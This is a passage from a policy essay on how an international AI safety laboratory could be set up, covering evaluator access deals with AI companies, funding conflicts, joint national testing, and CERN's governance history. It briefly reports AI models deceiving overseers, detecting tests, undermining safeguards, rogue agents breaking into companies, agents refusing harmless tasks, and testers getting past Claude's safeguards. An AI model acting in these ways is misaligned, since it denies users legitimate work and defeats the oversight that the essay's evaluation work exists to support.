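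Giving access to individuals instead of countries would damage trust less. An outer member could nominate a scientist for clearance, and that scientist could see the evidence and tell the government whether the conclusion was sound, without revealing the details. A few governments would reject some of the nominees, as they do with nuclear inspectors. The laboratory could also guarantee that every member received every rating at the same time, along with any warning it needed to protect itself. The inner group would then know more about how a danger worked but would not hear of it first.

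## What would the laboratory depend on AI companies for?

A joint AI safety laboratory would be in a weaker position than CERN, which gets magnets and computers from companies but owns its accelerator and doesn't publish verdicts on its suppliers' products. Even if the laboratory's member governments kept no secrets from one another, the companies it had to judge would still own the most capable models. It would need their permission to examine the models, and would probably also want their computing power and staff.

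### The terms companies offer outsiders

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each arranged for outside evaluators to work inside the company. The terms of those arrangements are the best available guide to what a joint laboratory could get by asking.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) offered more, announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR, an American nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a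 redaction was justified.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

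Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one group's access. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can use a few models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for non-public information to be removed. At least one of the models is for OpenAI's internal use only, and Transluce can't publish any results about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

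Apollo, which studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them, has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its terms, under which OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Can the company block publication? | What can it ask to remove? | Another important term |
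|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team inside Anthropic | No | Information in narrow, preset categories | METR can criticise the redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Only results about internal-only models | Any non-public information | Transluce can say if redactions affected its conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | No general veto | Confidential information, including evidence | Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |

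The terms don't settle how much an assessor will see. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the restriction could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

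It is too early to know who is right. But the public knows about the dispute partly because OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential, and a joint laboratory should insist on it before starting work.

### What METR saw but could not publish

In October, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had read examples withheld from the public version of the report, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was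 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

They could tell readers this but not show them the examples. The review fell under older terms than those announced that month. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but redacted nothing. So even when a company redacts nothing, readers may not have seen the evidence.

A second METR project faced heavier restrictions. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,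 on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

The concern is legitimate, and companies would raise it even more often with a laboratory whose members have their own AI industries. But a sceptic who thinks the true figure is 1.3 is left with little to check. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which began two months before the company announced narrower categories that may work better.

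METR still learned things that the public could not. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

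*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. An accountant can audit a company's books in private because accountants agree on how to add them up. Experts have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so other experts need to see the evidence and argue about it. This is a serious problem for a joint laboratory because, even with excellent access, the laboratory might produce only an expert opinion that outsiders have to take on trust.

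### The price of staying on good terms

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to come back next year has a reason to be tactful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that any of the four could have dropped out silently before approving the use of its private information. It also says that METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

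METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is often good practice. The missing comparisons matter more, because one of the best arguments for an international laboratory is that it could compare rival companies' models, as Chatham House suggests. An evaluator gives up those comparisons when it needs to keep all the companies willing to take part.

Money doesn't explain METR's caution. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study of AI's effect on research, although it used free tokens (the units companies use to measure and charge for model use). In August, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. A joint laboratory could have a generous public budget and still soften its reports to keep its access.

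Twenty governments would have more bargaining power than a nonprofit, because a company that shut them out might face new regulation. But governments also want AI companies to build data centres and offices in their countries, and a minister negotiating one of those deals might not want the laboratory to antagonise the company.

### Credits from the companies

Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will rely on AI companies for computing and technical support as well as access to models. The government will put £100 million into the lab, which will use AI to spot new biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its models. Anthropic will add up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). When the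 government announced the lab in October, it had not named a director, a site or a start date.

The two companies could therefore provide two-thirds of the lab's nominal resources without giving it any cash. The lab can't pay salaries with credits, just as it can't with a government's in-kind contribution. A credit may also cost the company much less than its face value. If running a model costs a company 40p for every £1 it charges, a £100 million credit costs it £40 million.

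This is a reasonable bargain for a biosecurity lab, which mainly needs good models and whose first tasks don't include judging its donors. A safety laboratory with the same funding would test the companies that supplied two-thirds of its resources. It could lose a third of its resources by publishing one harsh report.

The credits could also distort the research even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose a researcher can study OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for free but has to pay to study Google's. The researcher will probably choose the free ones, and the laboratory will end up knowing the least about Google's.

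Funding can damage trust even if it doesn't change the results. In 2024 OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and had access to most of them. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and no evidence has emerged that it did, but many people found the score less impressive once they knew who had paid.

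An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence about what happens when inspectors depend on the firms they inspect. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

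A joint laboratory could copy the pool by having companies pay in cash under a fixed formula and then buying whatever computing it needed. Nvidia's recent pledge of $250 million in computing for British safety research creates a milder conflict of interest, because Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers and has less reason to care which of them does badly in a test. It still has a reason to prefer that nobody slows AI development.

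### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

In 2025 Britain's AI safety institute advertised research posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, while Anthropic advertised some research jobs at about $315,000 to $560,000, excluding shares. The top of the British range was worth about $190,000, or three-fifths of the bottom of Anthropic's. Shares make the gap much wider. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

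Some good people will accept the lower salary. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined the British institute early on and became its chief scientist. But the institute was small and new and had the prime minister's attention, and a laboratory in its eighth year might find it harder to recruit such people.

Paying a hundred researchers $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of a large supercomputer. The obstacle to higher salaries is more likely to be political, because few ministers would want to defend paying a public employee twice as much as the head of government.

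Higher salaries wouldn't remove the conflicts of interest. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Many experienced recruits would arrive with shares in a former employer, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. The laboratory could keep these recruits from testing that employer's models, but those are the models they understand best.

A tester who hopes to join a company next year also has a reason not to annoy it. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include cooling-off periods. A joint laboratory could make its staff wait a year before joining a company they had tested, though the longer the wait, the less attractive its jobs would be.

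### Could the law require access?

Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the team's daily work, but a bank can't turn its examiners away, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Anthropic and other companies have also pledged to work with independent evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but they could drop a pledge much more easily than they could avoid a legal requirement.

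The European Union already has some of the necessary powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, if the company's documents leave doubts about compliance or the model may pose a serious risk across the Union. It can appoint independent experts to test the model, and these could include a joint laboratory. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

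These powers mainly help with models that companies offer in Europe. A company could use a stronger model internally for months before selling it, or keep it out of Europe. In 2024 Meta declined to release image-reading versions of its Llama models in the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation. The United States could reach most of these models because the leading companies are American, but it would have to let a foreign or international body use its powers.

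Legal powers also don't guarantee a tough inspector. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the American savings bank Washington Mutual paid compulsory fees that covered more than a tenth of the budget of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Examiners found serious weaknesses at the bank for years, but the agency rarely forced it to fix them, and the bank collapsed in September 2008.

A law cannot make a company's engineers helpful either. Regulators had the legal right to test Volkswagen's diesel cars, but the cars contained software that detected the official test and cut emissions while it ran. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the fraud by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. A joint laboratory should likewise buy access to released models through ordinary accounts and compare their behaviour there with their behaviour in official tests. This would be a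 useful check even on an honest company, because models sometimes detect tests without being designed to.

Legally required access is the strongest answer to the laboratory's dependence on AI companies, because it is the only one that lets testers examine an unwilling company's own model. It works best alongside voluntary cooperation, which can let testers have candid conversations that no court could order.

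### More suppliers, or different models

Having several suppliers would help with computing. If ten companies each provided 5 per cent of the laboratory's budget, it could survive losing any one of them. Several suppliers would not help with model access, because each company is the only supplier of its own model, and permission from Google would not help the laboratory find out whether an OpenAI model is safe.

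A larger group could still put pressure on any company that refused. If the laboratory published a list of participating companies each year, people would notice who was missing. METR's silent exit option removed that pressure. It was probably included because some companies would not otherwise have joined a first attempt. A laboratory backed by governments could do without that option.

The laboratory could also train its own models, which would let it examine the weights and training data and publish whatever was safe to publish. Small models are enough for some important research, such as training a model to hide a bad habit and then checking whether tests find it. But a small model may lack the abilities that make the largest ones dangerous, and even training an expensive frontier model would not show the laboratory whether a particular company's model was safe.

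Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a much cheaper way to gain some independence. The laboratory would not need a company's permission to study a model's internals, and the company could not withdraw the copy afterwards. These models are also fairly close to the frontier. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leaders. At the pace Epoch AI measured in September, that gap would be 3.5 to 7 points on Epoch's index.

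DeepSeek was describing its own product, and newer models have since appeared on both sides. Companies also keep some of their strongest models for internal use, so the gap is wider than a comparison of released models suggests. If a dangerous ability first appeared in one of those internal models, a laboratory that studied only open-weight models might not see it until many months later, when anyone could download a model that had it.

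A six-month lag hardly matters for research into methods. The laboratory could also develop and rehearse its tests on open-weight models, so that its staff wouldn't waste any of the two weeks a company might allow them with a new model.

Open-weight models are least useful for studying what happens inside a company. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came from the company's private examples, and Apollo wants to know whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use. A laboratory could not investigate either issue by studying open-weight models alone.

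## Would a network of national institutes do better than one laboratory?

Governments can test AI models together without setting up a laboratory, and some have done so for two years. The institutes of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to a network that has no founding treaty or building.

Ten countries and the European Union announced the idea of a network in Seoul in May 2024. When the network first met in San Francisco that November, three members had already finished a joint test. Governments also announced more than $11 million for research, as Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, but the money was for studying AI-generated content, not for the network itself. The members have published no common budget, and each institute appears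 to cover its own costs.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

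The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first common guidance. It covers how to choose automated tests, run them and record the results, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by UK AISI, the British institute. They plan to work on AI agents next. Twenty months is a long time for non-binding guidance, but the members were also running tests for much of that period.

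### What the joint tests found

The network has published three exercises, the last of which had two separate halves.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, and questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with checks by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in 10 languages |
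| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Anonymous | Agent tasks in 9 languages |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | Britain, the European Union, Australia | Two anonymous open models | Hacking challenges |

The first exercise checked whether three institutes could get the same result from the same model. They chose a model that anyone could download and some old tests on which it was likely to score well. On the maths problems, the model at first scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore and 96.4 per cent in the United States, so it seemed to make almost three times as many mistakes in Singapore. The institutes compared their code and found differences in how it picked out the final answer and how long it let the model reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

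The institutes could not fix the gap in their reading test scores the same way, because nobody had made a mistake. The American institute scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The American approach would usually be the right one for testing a dangerous ability, since a determined criminal would also try to get the best performance from the model.

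Singapore led the second exercise, though the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) also lists Japan and Britain as leaders. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English. One model gave acceptable answers 85 per cent of the time on average, and the other 74 per cent. Attempts to trick the models past their safeguards worked best. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them.

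A third AI model marked the answers, and people who knew each language checked its marking. They disagreed with it on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. In these cases, the tested model had often begun with a warning and then helped anyway, and the AI marker had treated the warning as enough.

The Canadian team found a problem that a laboratory in one country could easily have missed. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

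Every member except the United States took part in the third exercise, which tested agents. In Singapore's half, the two agents passed an average of 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks. These scores make the agents look less safe than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed in one of these two ways. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also warn in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that they had only 156 tasks per language and ran each one once.

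In Britain's half, three teams ran two models on hacking challenges and changed one setting at a time. Most of the changes made little difference. Raising the token limit per attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped. Making the output more random lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. (The full report calls the affected model E, while the summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, calls it F.) The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

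These results are useful to people who design tests. A government can learn much less from them about whether the most capable models are safe, because the members mostly ran public tests and their reports describe no special access to an unreleased model.

### Who gets to run the models

The members did not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published record of all three exercises and finds that the institutes leading each one also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, translated the test into Kiswahili and marked answers, but Singapore ran the tasks, and the record shows no case of Kenya running a model itself.

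The same is true of Canada, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. Canada set aside C$50 million for its institute over five years, or about £6 million a year, while Britain's has had about £66 million a year. The Canadians may also have preferred to spend their time on languages and analysis. Adan and colleagues say they can't tell from the documents whether either country chose its role.

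The AI markers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya could report the errors in Kiswahili but did not control the marking software, and no Indian institute belonged to the network. Two or three well-funded members can direct nearly everything in the network, which is almost the opposite of ITER's weak centre.

Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network, but smaller groups have continued. In 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues), which tested whether agents leak private information while doing ordinary office work. Each institute built its own version of the same 12 tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, and they tested three agents. No agent did everything correctly and safely. Agents often finished a task successfully but looked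 up information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong person.

Building every task twice let the institutes check whether a result depended on one team's software, which had been the main problem in the first exercise.

### Tests before release

The American and British institutes have gone further than the network. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. They got around Claude's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts. The American team found that o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model it tested.

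The arrangement continued after the change of government in Washington. In 2025 the renamed American institute found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

All of this depended on the companies' consent. The framework that the White House settled on in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models was also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Rogue AI agents had broken into companies just weeks earlier. A joint laboratory might find consent harder to get, because a company willing to share an unreleased model with two governments may not be willing to share it with twenty.

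### One host and many backers

Governments have also jointly funded AI safety work without setting up a new institution. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025, gives grants for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its backers include the Canadian institute, charities and companies. Its funding grew from £15 million at launch to more than £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants, to researchers in eight countries.

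This is close to a common fund. Researchers apply for money, and a Canadian contribution doesn't have to be spent on contracts in Canada. But OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back it. The grants don't fund assessments of these companies' models, but the programme could still neglect research that the companies would find inconvenient.

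The International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on AI's abilities and risks, has a similar structure. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and UK AISI hosts the secretariat. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated advisers. The advisers could comment on drafts, but the writers had the final say, so they avoided the kind of line-by-line bargaining that climate summaries go through. However, the writers rely mainly on published research, so they cannot report what companies keep to themselves.

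The United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026, but the report still came out with the support of about 30 countries and international organisations, including China.

Similarly, the United States was the network's first chair but did not take part in its July 2025 exercise. The exercise was still the largest the network had run. The United States remained a member and hosted the network's meeting in San Diego that December. In February 2026 the American institute, now called CAISI, promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (CAISI, 2026).

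The network survived American reluctance partly because it required so little of its members. It would be more exposed to a change of government in Britain, which now coordinates the network and hosts both other projects, so a new British minister could weaken all three with a single budget cut.

### How Britain kept fusion to itself

A strong national institute can also obstruct a joint laboratory, as happened in European fusion research almost thirty years before talks on ITER began.

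In 1958 CERN's managers proposed to study the future of fusion with Euratom, the new European atomic energy community. They wanted new work partly to keep the engineers who had been building CERN's first large accelerator, which was nearly finished. France and Italy were behind in fusion and wanted a joint effort, but Britain was well ahead. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) describes how British delegates got the plan reduced to a study group that could exchange information but do no research. H. L. Verry, an adviser to the delegation, admitted privately that others could see this as "sabotage of the French and Italians' interest".

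John Adams, the British engineer building CERN's accelerator, led the group. In 1959, while still leading the group, he was also planning a new national fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford, which he was to direct. The group met ten times and seems to have broken up in 1964, the year Culham's construction ended. By then CERN had dropped its small fusion programme, and the programme's leader had moved to a Euratom group in Italy.

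Rivalry between laboratories was only part of the reason. Fusion research was linked to hydrogen bombs. Britain had just restored its nuclear partnership with the United States and distrusted Euratom. Some of CERN's other members feared that fusion would take money and people away from particle physics. Working separately also had a reasonable scientific case, because nobody knew which kind of machine would succeed and several laboratories could try different ones.

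In 1970 Britain's atomic energy authority concluded that closer cooperation was becoming important because fusion machines were growing too large for one country. The joint machine, JET, started up in 1983 at Culham. That national laboratory, which had competed with the idea of a European one, provided JET's site and many of its staff.

Britain is in a similar position with AI. It has one of the best-funded institutes, good relations with the leading companies and a central place in every project described above. A joint laboratory might take away its staff and influence, while a country with no institute would gain a great deal from joining.

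The financial pressure that led to JET may be weaker this time. Britain can afford the equipment needed to test a model, so it could go on working alone or with the United States for many years. That would change if safety research came to depend on training models as large as the AI companies' own.

### A laboratory, a network or an inspectorate

Some research is hard to divide among institutes, which is one argument for a single laboratory. For example, planting a hidden flaw in a very large model to see whether testers can find it would take one team and one big cluster for months. The Alignment Project's £27 million averages at most £450,000 for each of its first 60 grants, which is enough to pay for a few researchers but not for a cluster.

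Legitimacy is another good argument for a joint laboratory. In 2025 the US institute, CAISI, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The US commerce secretary announced the results and warned that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may well have been right, but China had little reason to accept them from an institute whose job includes promoting American AI. China would find it harder to dismiss results from a laboratory it helped to run.

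Supporters of a network can reply that a joint laboratory does not exist and might take years to set up, while the network had test results six months after governments announced it. National institutes can also use their own governments' secrets, and companies already know the institutes. If one institute does poor work, the others can notice, as the American and British teams did with Singapore's maths score. But the network's quick results came from comparing methods on models that were already available, and it has not shown that ten institutes can agree on a verdict about a new and dangerous model.

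Many critics of a "CERN for AI" want neither a single laboratory nor a network of institutes. They think the world lacks governments willing to stop a company from doing something dangerous more than it lacks safety research, and that another laboratory would let politicians merely appear to act on the problem. They want governments to agree first on red lines that no AI developer may cross, and then to set up inspectors on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both called for a similar agency for AI.

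In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how governments could build international AI regulation in stages. National institutes would test frontier models and develop their network. Governments would agree on safeguards at AI summits, and a new International AI Agency would begin to monitor compliance and later trial inspections of data centres. Countries would have a reason to join because only those with an approved system of regulation could import the most advanced chips.

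The small number of chip suppliers makes this plan more feasible. But Belfield assumes that leading AI will keep needing enormous computing power, and says the plan would be much less attractive if it didn't. The network has also moved away from the path he describes. Since he wrote, it has concentrated on the science of measurement, and nothing it has published suggests that it is becoming an inspectorate.

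An inspectorate would need more political agreement than a laboratory, because it would have power over companies and governments that did not want to be inspected. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but the treaty that required most countries to accept full nuclear inspections did not come into force until 1970. Even then, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s without discovering its secret weapons programme, which came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991. Inspectors could also miss a secret data centre, though a very large one is difficult to hide because it uses so much electricity.

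The International Atomic Energy Agency has its own laboratories near Vienna and sends many of its samples to a network of approved laboratories in member countries. It removes each sample's country of origin so that the analysts cannot favour anyone. An AI inspectorate could send the same model to institutes in two countries and compare their results, but hiding the model's origin would be harder, since testers can often recognise a model by its writing style.

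## Which design choices have avoided these failures?

If governments choose a single laboratory, they can copy what has worked elsewhere. CERN has run for more than seventy years, mostly on cash contributions. The Spallation Neutron Source, an American facility for studying materials, combined the work of six laboratories and finished within budget. ITER performs better now than in 2014. All three have also had failures, which help show how much their rules mattered.

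### Cash and equal votes at CERN

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each member's payment on its average national income over three years. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. Approving the budget requires two-thirds of the members voting, while approving a new programme or appointing or dismissing a director-general requires two-thirds of all members. Admitting a new country is one of the few decisions that require unanimity.

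CERN now has 25 members, so 17 of them can approve a programme. The 17 that pay least provide only about a fifth of the budget but could in theory outvote the eight that pay the rest. In practice the large contributors don't need extra votes to get what they want, because they can refuse to pay. Germany, the largest, pushed hardest for a budget cut in 1996, and CERN had to accept one. Some of CERN's committees may also take money into account. A vote on its purchasing rules apparently needed the support of members that pay 51 per cent of contributions (CERN, 2017).

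The treaty protects the laboratory's independence by forbidding staff to take instructions from any government and by removing the vote of any member that owes more than two years' contributions.

CERN also keeps its accelerators in one place, though it nearly gave that up. In the 1960s its members planned a second laboratory for a much larger accelerator. Several countries offered sites, and the members argued for years over where to build it. John Adams, who had built CERN's first large accelerator, ended the argument in 1970 by proposing to put the new one next to the existing laboratory. This saved money because the old accelerator could feed particles into the new one. It also meant that no country had to lose a contest for the site. Both machines later became part of the chain that supplies the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). By the time CERN started on the LHC, it had staff who had been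 building accelerators together for decades.

### The overrun of 2001

Experienced staff and a cash budget did not keep the LHC's costs under control. In September 2001, managers revealed that it would cost 850 million Swiss francs more than the 2.6 billion allowed. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) gives the main causes.

| Cause | Extra cost (million Swiss francs) |
|---|---|
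| Assembling the magnets | 180 |
| Magnet prototypes that were not in the plan | 150 |
| Outside contractors | 150 |
| Computing | 120 |
| Digging a cavern for one of the detectors | 70 |
| Less money than expected from non-members | 50 |
| A larger CERN contribution to the detectors | 50 |
| Smaller items | about 80 |

The LHC's extra cost came to 850 million francs, but only 480 million of that was for things in the original LHC budget. CERN's general budget was supposed to cover the rest. Luciano Maiani, the director-general, therefore put the overrun at 18 per cent, which he called not excessive for such a complex project (Maiani 2002, *Changing the culture of big science*). That is a fair judgement of the engineering, but CERN still had to find the full 850 million.

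The LHC's budget contained no contingency. When CERN's council approved the project in 1996, it also cut CERN's funding by 900 million francs. Roger Cashmore, a research director at CERN, told Physics World that Americans would have taken the base price and added 40 per cent. On a base price of 2.6 billion francs, that would have given CERN a reserve of 1.04 billion, enough to cover the overrun.

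Poor management made the LHC's problems worse. CERN Courier's *Committee affirms LHC as global priority* (2002) reports that an outside committee found "serious weaknesses" in cost control, contract management and financial reporting. The committee's chairman, Robert Aymar, who was running ITER at the time, said in CERN Bulletin's *A view from outside* that staff had wanted the physics and technology to be as perfect as possible and had not thought much about cost. He also said they had kept giving time to other experiments after 1996, when the LHC should have come first. CERN did not count salaries in the cost of a job, which made work by its own staff look cheaper than it was.

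CERN's members showed little enthusiasm for a request for 4 per cent more money. Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002) reported that CERN instead postponed the LHC's start to 2007, spread the payments until 2010, planned to shut two older accelerators for all of 2005 and moved engineers to the LHC. CERN also cut research on future accelerators. Only months earlier, Maiani had said that a delay to ease the finances would be unacceptable.

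The rescue meant cutting other physicists' experiments. One of those physicists, Friedrich Dydak, had pointed out that only half of the field wanted to use the LHC. But the rescue worked, and physicists used the LHC to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN could make these cuts because one management controlled the money and staff of all its programmes. ITER is building only one machine, so its director has no other programme to cut. An AI laboratory with a common budget could move people and computing between projects as CERN did. The cuts would probably fall on long-term research, because a company or minister waiting for a test result would complain long before anyone noticed that the research had stopped.

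### A return rule that seldom costs anything

CERN also tries to spread contracts among its members, but much less strictly than the European Space Agency does with geographical return. CERN calculates a coefficient similar to the agency's and calls a member "poorly balanced" if the result is below 1.

Under CERN's *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (2025), a firm from a country that has had less than its share of contracts can win one by matching the lowest bid, if its own bid was within 20 per cent of it. Suppose a French firm offers to supply some equipment for 1 million francs, a German firm for 1.1 million and a Norwegian firm for 1.3 million. France has had its share of contracts, while Germany and Norway have not. The German firm can have the contract if it cuts its price to 1 million, and CERN pays the same whether or not it does. The Norwegian firm's bid is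 too high to get that chance.

*Proposed revisions of the Procurement Rules* (Unnervik, 2023) reports that CERN used this rule eight times in 2018 and twice in 2022, and in about 2.5 per cent of tenders from 2018 to 2022. A firm that can submit the lowest bid and still lose under the rule may not bother to bid again. CERN can also restrict a tender to firms from the member states with the worst returns, which Unnervik acknowledges may raise prices.

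Members of the European Space Agency would not tolerate the way CERN's contracts are distributed. CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025* (2025) lists only 11 members as well balanced and treats it as a success that just two, Norway and Israel, have return coefficients below 0.4. A member with a coefficient of 0.4 that pays 2 per cent of the budget gets 0.8 per cent of the eligible contracts. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* shows that, for the year to February 2027, the two largest contributors, Germany and Britain, are below 1, while the host countries, France and Switzerland, are not. Governments accept this because they mainly want their physicists to have access to the accelerators. An AI laboratory could copy CERN's rule, but it would also have to offer its members something they wanted more than contracts.

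### Why detectors built in kind still worked

The LHC's detectors seem to contradict the case for cash contributions. CERN pays for its accelerators mainly from its budget, but institutes around the world built most of the detectors as in-kind contributions (Wells 2022, *Governance of LHC collaborations*). ATLAS, one of the two largest, has more than 3,000 members. It worked despite having far more contributors than ITER and a great many interfaces.

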